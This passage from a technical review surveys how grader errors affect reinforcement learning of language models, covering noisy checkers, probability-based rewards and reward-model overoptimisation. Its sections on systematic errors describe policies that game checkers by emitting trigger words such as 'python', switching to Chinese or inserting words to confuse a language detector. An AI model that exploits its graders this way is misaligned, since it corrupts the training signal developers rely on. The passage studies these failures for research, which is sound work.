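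At first, good answers and empty ones both become more common. In a simple model where each kind of response grows at a rate equal to its acceptance rate minus the average, good answers rise from 5% to about 31%. By then the grader accepts 90% of all responses, the same as for good ones, so good answers no longer have an advantage. They then decline towards zero while the average reward keeps rising. By the end, nearly all the bad responses are of the kind that always passes, so the false-positive rate approaches 100% and $J$ is about −0.1. $J$ changes even though the grader does not, because it is an average over the policy's current responses.

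*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random grading errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is good. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other feature of the prompt or response, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such features, so the rates of systematic errors can change during training, while those of random errors stay fixed.

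### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, sampling eight programs per problem, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They ran unit tests on each program and randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model scored 12.8%.

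| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning follows the sign of $J$, as the theory predicts. The speed doesn't fit as well. A grader with $J=-0.1$ should damage the policy slowly, but it destroyed nearly all of the policy's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies wrote longer responses, which the software cut off and scored as zero, lowering $J$ further. The experiment also can't show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy, because scores were still rising when training stopped.

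At $J=0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The difference is only about eight problems out of 594, but the formula predicts it. If every prompt had the average success rate of 12.8%, the expected advantage gap in groups of eight would be 0.75 for the grader with only false negatives and 0.60 for the one with only false positives. The gap is smaller with false positives because they add more variation to the rewards when most responses are bad.

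In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) asked whether it matters how errors are grouped. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. In the main experiment, they flipped the results for a whole group at once. With no flips, the average score late in training was 0.890. Flipping up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, although the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Flipping 30% lowered it by two points, and flipping 40% or more lowered it substantially.

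Flipping individual responses did more damage than flipping whole groups. At a flip rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual responses flipped, compared with 0.891 with whole groups flipped and 0.900 with clean training. Flipping individual test results gave 0.854. The two settings with individual flips had only two runs each, but there is good reason to expect the difference. Flipping a whole group reverses all its advantages, so at a flip rate of $p$ the average update is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one. A group with equal rewards still has equal rewards after the flip, so flipping it does no harm. But flipping one response in an all-wrong group of eight creates a single false success with an advantage of 2.65. At a flip rate of 10%, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one flipped response.

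Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, expected the opposite, that flipping the rewards of individual responses would hardly matter. They therefore reversed the reward of every response to an affected question. They used PPO, which doesn't compare responses within a group. With flips on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

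Another of their experiments makes this tolerance less impressive. They rewarded the same model for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking the answers, and it peaked at 70.2%. So most of the improvement from 5% didn't depend on correct rewards. Checking the answers added less than six points to the peak, and the 40% noise removed nearly four of them.

Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same test fell to zero when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. $J$ was 0.4, so the theory predicts slow learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to Llama's weaker reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports a more specific explanation, that tolerance depends on how well a model already handles the task. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B coped with spurious rewards and Llama-3.1-8B did not, but neither model gained from them on difficult logic problems.

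### Experiments with errors a policy can exploit

Egashira and colleagues built systematic errors into an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for up to 500 steps with four responses per question, then tested them on 500 new questions. The table gives the accuracy of a single attempt.

| Checker's errors during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
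|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

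The two trigger words led to different results because the models answered differently with each. Models trained with "Certainly" wrote the word and then worked through the problem as usual. Once nearly every response contained it, nearly every reward was 1, so the advantages disappeared and learning stopped. Models trained with "python" wrote something resembling a program, followed by an invented output, and lost the ability to do the sum. A model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

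To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues calculate each trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing it would have under a perfect checker. It is positive if those responses tend to be better than the rest. The researchers tested 51 three-word phrases, with one training run for each. The phrase "reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8% of responses before training. The policy learned to repeat the prompt, so final accuracy was 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The policy stopped using it before it could become dominant, and accuracy reached 89%. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau.

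The overall error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the results were worse than with the full range, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

How reliably the trigger works also matters. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, neither model exploited it, possibly because honest arithmetic soon succeeded more than half the time and therefore earned more. This would also explain why Qwen began to collapse and then partly recovered when the trigger worked 80% of the time. It is a likelier explanation than the one in Gupta and Joshi's survey, that the conditional advantage was too low, because conditional advantage depends only on true correctness and doesn't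 change with how often the trigger works.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic. A checker that rejects every answer on a subject is harder to get around, because no change of wording would earn a reward.

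Using a perfect checker for some of the steps helped, but the share needed depended on the error. When the error made training plateau, using the perfect checker for one step in ten was enough that training was only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it for half the steps.

### Why some studies call noise harmless and others call it destructive

Earlier researchers reported large gains from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key of supposedly wrong answers that the model itself had written. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked those answers and found that at least 16.4% were right. After removing these, they trained the same model on 12,769 problems whose answer keys were all wrong. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for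 putting its answer in a box.

Wrong keys are worse than random flips for two reasons. First, a flip rewards every wrong answer to a question equally, and if the program draws new flips each time, as Plesner and colleagues did, no mistake is rewarded consistently. A wrong key rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up and always rejects the right answer, so $J$ is negative for that question even if it is positive for the dataset as a whole. Second, the wrong keys in this experiment were mistakes the model was already inclined to make.

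Even so, the two sides disagree more about how to describe the losses than about their size. Zhu and Kang found that accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about 3 points when half the answer keys were wrong. Lv and colleagues found a drop of nearly 4 points with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, and described their model as robust. The figures are only roughly comparable because the models and algorithms differed, but neither "harmless" nor "destructive" fits losses of this size.

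Noisy rewards look more harmless than they are when the model has already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen them before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and incorrect rewards produced little or none.

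Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes made by people. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is the most relevant result for a developer with a real dataset, and it supports spending money on checking the answers.

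### How often real graders are wrong

The next table gives measured error rates for four mathematics graders. The first two rows are from a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, and the last two are from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025).

| Grader | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
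| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, a reward model | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |

All four are well above zero, so random errors at these rates would only slow learning. Developers who know the error rates can also correct the rewards for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports that this correction, with AceMath-7B-RM as the grader, raised a small Llama model's score on grade-school problems from 52.5% to 59.2%. But the correction assumes that errors are random. Zhu and Kang tried a similar correction on wrong answer keys, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO.

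Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and they do so more often as answers become less uniform. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. In another study they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

Unit tests mostly err by accepting faulty programs. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 19–29%. Tests written by language models can instead be too strict. In one sample of software repairs, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the known correct fix. Weak tests don't always damage the policy. In another study Gupta and Joshi describe, weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on other problems, apparently because the policy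 never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

A positive $J$ on a test set does not guarantee that training with a judge will help. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. If the test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy would correspond to $J=0.62$, and random errors at that level would still have let the policy improve. Plesner and colleagues saw a milder effect when they replaced their unit tests with a model that predicted the results. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in a single run of each.

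Test sets can mislead partly because they contain few of the responses that matter most. Checking the grader from the worked example by hand on 1,000 responses, 50 of them good, gives $J$ to within about 0.09, which is enough to show that it is positive. But if one response in 10,000 has a feature that always earns a reward, the sample has a 90% chance of containing no such response. A training run with 5.3 million graded answers, like DeepSeek's, would reward about 530 of them even if the policy never learned to produce more.

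The policy's ordinary mistakes also change as it improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of judges working without reference answers, in which the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger and their mistakes more convincing. That study compared different models and didn't follow one through training, so how fast a grader's accuracy falls during a run is still unknown. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

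## Can a reference answer replace an automatic checker?

Rule-based checkers reject many correct answers because of their wording. When the reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", for example, they reject "Quantum physics is not deterministic". To avoid this, some developers have trained a second model to decide whether the response and the reference mean the same thing. Others have rewarded the policy's reasoning according to how probable it makes the reference answer, which requires no second model.

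### A model that compares two answers

Most of the studies below use the same comparison model, General-Verifier. Its developers made it by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on examples generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and classifies the two answers as equivalent or not. The reward built on it also subtracts up to 0.5 when the answer's length differs from the reference's, so a correct but wordy answer can lose half its reward.

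*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures how well different graders separate right from wrong responses. People labelled eight responses to each of 50 general questions, and each grader's score was how often it ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A rule-based checker scored 0.61 and General-Verifier 0.69. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, this score equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is Youden's J, so the two scores correspond to J values of 0.22 and 0.38. On mathematics questions, the rule-based checker did better, scoring 0.95 against General-Verifier's 0.92.

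BLEU, a comparison that takes less compute, counts the word sequences that two texts share. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) criticises it for missing the content that people care about. BLEU can give a high score to an answer that leaves out a crucial "not".

### Rewards from the probability of the reference

In the second approach, the policy produces reasoning $z$ and a final answer $a$ to the question $x$ as usual. A program then replaces $a$ with the reference answer $a^*$ and runs the policy over the text once to compute the probability $p_t$ of each of the $n$ reference tokens, given the question, the reasoning and the earlier reference tokens.

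VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, multiplies these probabilities:

$$R_{\text{VeriFree}}=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t$$

VeriFree rewards the policy with the probability that it would write exactly the reference answer after the reasoning it produced. This equals the average reward an exact-match checker would give if the policy answered many times after the same reasoning. Using the probability directly removes the randomness of sampling a single answer, but correct paraphrases still get no credit. VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer, and weights this training by the same probability. The weight matters because the policy shouldn't learn to write the reference answer "6" after reasoning that ends in 7.

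RLPR takes the mean instead of the product:

$$R_{\text{RLPR}}=\text{clip}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}p_t-r_0,\;0,\;1\Big)$$

Here $r_0$ is the mean probability of the reference answer's tokens when the policy sees only the question, so the reward measures how much the reasoning helped. Under GRPO, every response in a group has the same $r_0$, so subtracting it does not change the advantages. Only the clipping can change them, by setting the reward to zero when the reasoning makes the reference answer less likely than it is without reasoning.

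The table compares the product and the mean, along with the logarithm of the product, which some later methods use.

| Reference-token probabilities | Product | Mean | Log of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.90 | −0.3 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.0405 | 0.62 | −3.2 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.60 | −4.8 |
| 100 tokens at 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.90 | −10.5 |

One unexpected word reduces the product to nearly zero but lowers the mean by only a third. This is useful when the word is a harmless synonym, such as "renal" where the policy expected "kidney", but less so when the word is "not". A policy that gives "not" a probability of 0.01 would almost always state the opposite of the reference, yet its reasoning still receives a reward of 0.60. Reasoning that made "not" likely would receive a higher reward, so comparing rewards within the group still favors the better reasoning, but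 the difference shrinks as the answer gets longer. In a 100-token answer, one token can change the mean by at most 0.01.

Neither method grades the answer that the policy actually wrote. Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), which Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) propose in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, does. It asks how likely the policy would be to write the reference, given that it wrote $a$. To estimate this, it uses the reasoning $z_1,\dots,z_M$ from several responses to the same question:

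$$R_{\text{CER}}(a)=\frac{\sum_{j}\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z_j)}{\sum_{j}\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)}$$

CER averages the reference answer's probability, giving more weight to reasoning likely to produce $a$. The answer "Quantum physics is not deterministic" earns a reward because the same reasoning often leads to "No". Xiao and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the exact-match success rate, so CER spreads the same total reward over more answers.

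CER gives partial credit to some wrong answers. On a counting problem whose answer is 14, it gave 0.752 to "14", 0.313 to "13" and 0.00004 to "94". The answer 13 received a reward because reasoning that led to 13 often led to 14 as well. Xiao and colleagues attribute its score to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance.

### The main experiments

The next table gives each method's result with its largest Qwen model, next to a model trained with General-Verifier. All scores are percentages.

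| Method | Base model | Training questions | Test | Untrained | General-Verifier | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | Qwen3-8B | 61,000, with answers under seven tokens | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| RLPR | Qwen2.5-7B | 77,000, no mathematics | Seven benchmarks | 40.9 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| CER | Qwen3-8B | 50,000 at university level, no mathematics | Six benchmarks | 38.9 | 51.8 | 52.3 |

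All three methods scored much higher than the untrained model but only slightly higher than the comparison model. The slight leads may only reflect variation between runs. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of up to 2.4 points between two runs of one method, in experiments with smaller models. An ordinary rule-based checker also did well, averaging 52.6% in the RLPR study and 51.7% in the CER study. The general-knowledge tests in the VeriFree and CER studies were multiple-choice, so gains on them show better reasoning rather than better free-form answers.

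VeriFree did worse when other researchers ran it. It averaged 49.4% in the RLPR study and 48.4% in the CER study, behind General-Verifier both times. In the CER study it also fell behind exact matching (49.5%), although the two have the same objective on average. Answer length is a likely reason, because Xiao and colleagues selected that study's questions by subject and level, not by answer length. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean with the product in RLPR, their own method, the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%.

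Training without a second model saves memory but not necessarily time. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, training took 57.5 hours with General-Verifier, 58.7 hours with VeriFree, and 67.4 hours with CER using 16 pieces of reasoning per question.

### Sparse rewards and long reasoning

A probability reward can distinguish between responses even when the whole group is wrong, because some wrong responses make the reference answer more likely than others do. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rewards of 0.001 and 0.002 produce the same advantages as 0.1 and 0.2. If the small differences are noise, they affect the policy update as much as large differences would. RLPR therefore discards groups whose rewards vary unusually little, and leaving out this step lowered its TheoremQA score by 2.9 points.

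Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, use the log of the product as the reward and then adjust the advantage of each reasoning token. They compare the token's probability when the prompt includes the correct answer with its probability under the original model without that answer. Tokens that the answer makes more likely get a higher advantage. The adjustment can't reverse the sign of the advantage, and in the best setting it changes the advantage by at most 10%.

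Piao and Park trained Qwen2.5 models on 21,204 questions. On seven mathematics and science tests, the average was 31.5% with a binary reward, 31.5% with the log-probability reward alone and 34.0% with the token adjustment. On four general-knowledge tests, the averages were 34.6%, 36.4% and 37.0%. So the log-probability reward alone helped with general knowledge but not with mathematics and science. More than half of the token adjustment's 2.5-point gain in mathematics and science comes from one competition test, where the score rose from 20% to 30%. All scores on that test are multiples of 2.5%, so the rise is probably four problems out of 40. Piao and Park also warn that the adjustment may favour tokens that merely give away the answer or match its format.

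Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, found that as reasoning grew longer, responses with right and wrong answers received increasingly similar probability rewards, and rewards within each group varied less. Their proof assumes most of this conclusion, namely that the differences specific to each piece of reasoning fade with length, so their measurements are better evidence than the proof.

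Kao and colleagues' remedy is to sample fewer questions on which the policy is uncertain, and to penalise longer responses when a group's reasoning is all long and its rewards are close together. With Qwen3-4B, this raised RLPR's average over seven benchmarks from 56.2% to 58.0%, but the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 43.4% to 40.7%. They suggest that hard questions may need the long reasoning that the method discourages.

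### The ibuprofen question

A narrower version of the earlier example is the question "What is the most serious risk of taking ibuprofen with lisinopril?", with "kidney damage" as the reference answer. One response could reason soundly in medical vocabulary, while another could be muddled but use everyday words. The table gives invented probabilities for the answers that might follow each.

| Reasoning | "Kidney damage" | "Renal damage" | "No serious risk" |
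|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Muddled | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The sound reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the muddled reasoning 30% of the time. But VeriFree gives the sound reasoning 0.10 and the muddled reasoning 0.30, because it counts only the reference wording, "kidney damage". RLPR's mean token probability also ranks the muddled reasoning higher, at about 0.65 against 0.55, if "damage" is almost certain after "kidney". Using these two pieces of reasoning, CER gives "renal damage" 0.10 and "no serious risk" 0.28. The wrong answer scores higher because it tends to follow the muddled reasoning, which produces the reference wording more often. A competent comparison model would accept "kidney damage" and "renal damage" and reject "no serious risk".

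More reference answers per question would help, since "renal damage" could be one of them. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of each reference answer for mathematics problems and found slight improvements. The benefit could be larger in medicine, because mathematical answers have few common forms.

The reward also depends on what the policy already knows. If the reference names a rare side effect that the policy has seldom read about, the policy may give it a low probability even after sound reasoning. If the reference repeats a popular misconception, reasoning that reaches the same misconception gets a high reward. Kao and colleagues cite a study of models that process images and text, which found that after a model has reasoned, the probability it gives an answer increasingly reflects agreement with that reasoning rather than correctness. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation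 of 0.82 between test accuracy and the average probability of the reference, but they measured it across stages of training, when both were rising. It therefore doesn't show that the reward can pick the better of two responses to one question.

The patient's original question needs a longer answer. A 90-word reference has roughly 120 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the product of the probabilities is about 0.000003. If the probabilities are averaged instead, the word "kidney" counts for less than 1% of the mean, the same as "the". A rubric written from the reference could give the kidney warning its proper weight.

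Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested long references by training 3-billion-parameter models on about 50,000 mathematical proofs and, separately, about 50,000 general instructions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the reference text better. On proofs, the untrained Llama model's perplexity was 3.62. Training with the product left it unchanged, while training with the mean lowered it to 3.05 and training with the log-probability lowered it to 3.04. Ordinary imitation of the reference proofs, without reasoning, also lowered it to 3.04.

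With the successful rewards, the policy matched imitation by nearly eliminating its reasoning, which shrank from 474 tokens to 9. At the start of training, longer reasoning tended to make the reference less likely, so the policy learned to skip it. Penalties for short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier study beat imitation on long answers with a related reward, after training for about ten times as long.

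### A short story

The reference for a story prompt is only one of many good stories. A comparison model that checks for equivalence would reject every original story, and a reward based on the reference's probability would favour whatever planning made that text easier to predict. If the reference ends with a reconciliation, a plan for an equally moving farewell would probably score lower.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, try to reduce this dependence on one text. They add a small bonus to RLPR's reward when the policy finds its own answer slightly less likely than the reference. With $r$ as the mean token probability, the reward is

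$$0.99\,r(a^*)+0.01\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\max\big(r(a^*)-r(a),\,0\big),$$

and the bonus applies only if $\Delta$ is at most a tenth of $r(a^*)$. The idea is that such an answer is probably another way of saying the same thing. After training, the policy gave rewordings of the reference answers a higher probability than an RLPR-trained policy did.

Huang and colleagues report that DARL scores an average of 9.5 points higher than RLPR on seven tests of logic, coding and writing. DARL's bonus can't explain all of this gain. On three of the tests, RLPR averaged 52.8%, DARL without the bonus 59.2%, and DARL with it 62.6%. DARL without the bonus is essentially RLPR, so about two-thirds of the gain on these tests must come from other differences between the runs. The bonus is also at most about a thousandth of the main reward, although GRPO can magnify it when the rest of the reward barely varies.

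On WritingBench, where a trained judge scores the writing, the bonus seems to help. RLPR and DARL without the bonus both scored 67.5, and full DARL scored 70.9, but the standard instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model scored 80.7. The training data consisted of reasoning questions rather than stories, so the result is weak evidence on whether a reference story can serve as the reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention one method for fiction, VR-CLI, which uses unlabelled books as the training signal for reasoning.

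### Where a reference is enough

The evidence supports these methods for questions with a short, agreed answer that people may phrase differently, as in many science, economics or medicine questions. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* points out that the VeriFree and RLPR experiments used answers of about ten words or fewer. On such questions, a developer can expect a probability reward to work about as well as a small comparison model. The comparison model may be the safer choice in medicine, because VeriFree scored 1.5, 3.6 and 0.6 points below General-Verifier at the three model sizes on the health questions in MMLU-Pro. For long explanations, probability rewards have mostly matched plain imitation, which is simpler and takes less computation.

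## How do reward models and pairwise judges score open-ended answers?

Most stories and long explanations have no reference answer close enough to serve as a target, but readers can often say which of two versions they prefer. A reward model learns from many such choices to score a single response. A pairwise judge compares the policy's responses with one another during training, and each response earns a reward for the comparisons it wins.

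### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the preferred one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the scores to the labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write it as

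$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)/\beta}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\beta$ sets how random the choices are. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the right-hand side is the sigmoid function $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$. Training then adjusts the scores to minimise the loss that Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give for a typical reward model:

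$$L=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to an answer that mentions the kidney risk of taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, and 0.5 to a vague answer. These scores predict an 82% chance that a labeller will prefer the specific answer. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is 0.20 and the update widens the gap between the scores a little. If the labeller preferred the vague answer, the loss is 1.70 and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient 4.5 times as large with respect to the gap.

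The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 100.5 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 0.5. A score of 2 therefore doesn't mean that a response is good. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable either, because the model was trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. GRPO avoids both problems by subtracting the average score of responses to the same prompt.

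The difference between two responses' scores measures how consistently labellers chose one over the other, not how much better it was. If labellers prefer an answer without a typing error to the same answer with one 95% of the time, the scores should differ by about 2.9. If they prefer a safe answer to a dangerous but persuasive one only two-thirds of the time, the scores should differ by about 0.7.

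The scores are also less reliable for responses unlike those in the training pairs, which often come from other models. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for medical questions on GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of answers, then used each in GRPO. The trained policy beat a stronger model 26.8% of the time when the reward model was trained on the starting policy's own answers, but only 22.4% when it was trained on answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much better model. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but that also doubled the data, and the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, did not improve.

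Even a reward model trained on the policy's own answers eventually has this problem. Pan and colleagues point out that training moves the policy towards text that was not in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

### When the score rises and quality falls

If a policy optimises an imperfect score for long enough, the score can keep rising while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect, called overoptimisation. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

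The gold score rose at first and later fell. With KL divergence as the measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $d$ as its square root, the curves fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one above). Best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Its gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

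Gao and colleagues also show that simple noise can't explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, true quality rises by half a point on average for each one-point rise in the proxy, so it improves more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall. True quality falls only if the noise is more extreme or the errors consistently favour some kind of bad response, such as responses containing the trigger words that accuracy checkers rewarded in the arithmetic experiments.

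Aouad and colleagues asked how much more optimisation extra data allows. In their simplified model, the achievable gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The limit comes from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The permitted drift should therefore increase only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model assumes that comparing some responses reveals nothing about the others, whereas developers train reward models precisely so that they generalise.

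Experiments by Aouad and colleagues support the slow growth of peak quality with the number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion, and raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%. On either curve, another tenfold increase in data would add only about a third as much quality as the 500-fold increase did. They tested best-of-$n$ and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy.

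Zhang and colleagues assume that the trained policy gives each response its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy score and $\beta$ is now the strength of the drift penalty. This weighting puts most of the probability on the highest-scoring responses, so errors in their scores matter far more than other errors. The table applies the formula to a policy that has moved about as far from its starting point as choosing the best of 50 responses would move it.

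| Error in the proxy's ranking | Average true percentile of the policy's responses |
|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| Reverses the order of the worst 90% | 97 |
| Reverses the order of the best 10% | 92 |
| Reverses the order of the best 90% | 12 |

A reward model can rank nine-tenths of the responses backwards with little harm if it ranks the best tenth correctly. Confusing excellent responses with great ones loses only six percentile points here, whereas the results collapse in the last row because poor responses get the highest scores. Keeping bad responses out of the top therefore matters more than ordering the good ones, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the key is telling excellent responses from great ones.

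Ranking good responses is still hard for real graders. Zhang and colleagues compared rubric scores with GPT-4.1's direct choices, and the two agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% from a stronger one. Ties counted as disagreements, so 40.3% isn't worse than guessing, but ties give the policy nothing to learn from. When the researchers revised the rubrics by contrasting several strong answers, agreement on the stronger model's pairs rose to between 47.9% and 49.2%, and quality held up longer in training before it fell.

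### Reward models that reason before scoring

A standard reward model gives a score without an explanation, while newer ones write an analysis first. *IRPM* (2026) describes how models such as RM-R1 and RRM learn to do this through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In training, they are rewarded when their verdict matches the recorded preference. A program can check that match even though it can't check the quality of an open-ended answer such as a story.

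*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which divides the work between two 8-billion-parameter models. A rubric generator reads the prompt and writes criteria, and a judge checks two responses against each criterion and picks a winner. Both models first learn by imitating examples, then take turns training with GRPO. While the judge trains, the rubrics stay fixed, and the judge receives rewards for agreeing with the recorded preference and for following the required format. While the generator trains, the judge stays fixed, and a rubric receives a reward if it leads the judge to the recorded preference.

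One test prompt describes the suffering that wars cause and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM's generator wrote a "hard rule" that the response must address thumb wars, and its judge then chose the response that did. JudgeLRM, another reasoning judge, chose a response about armed conflict.

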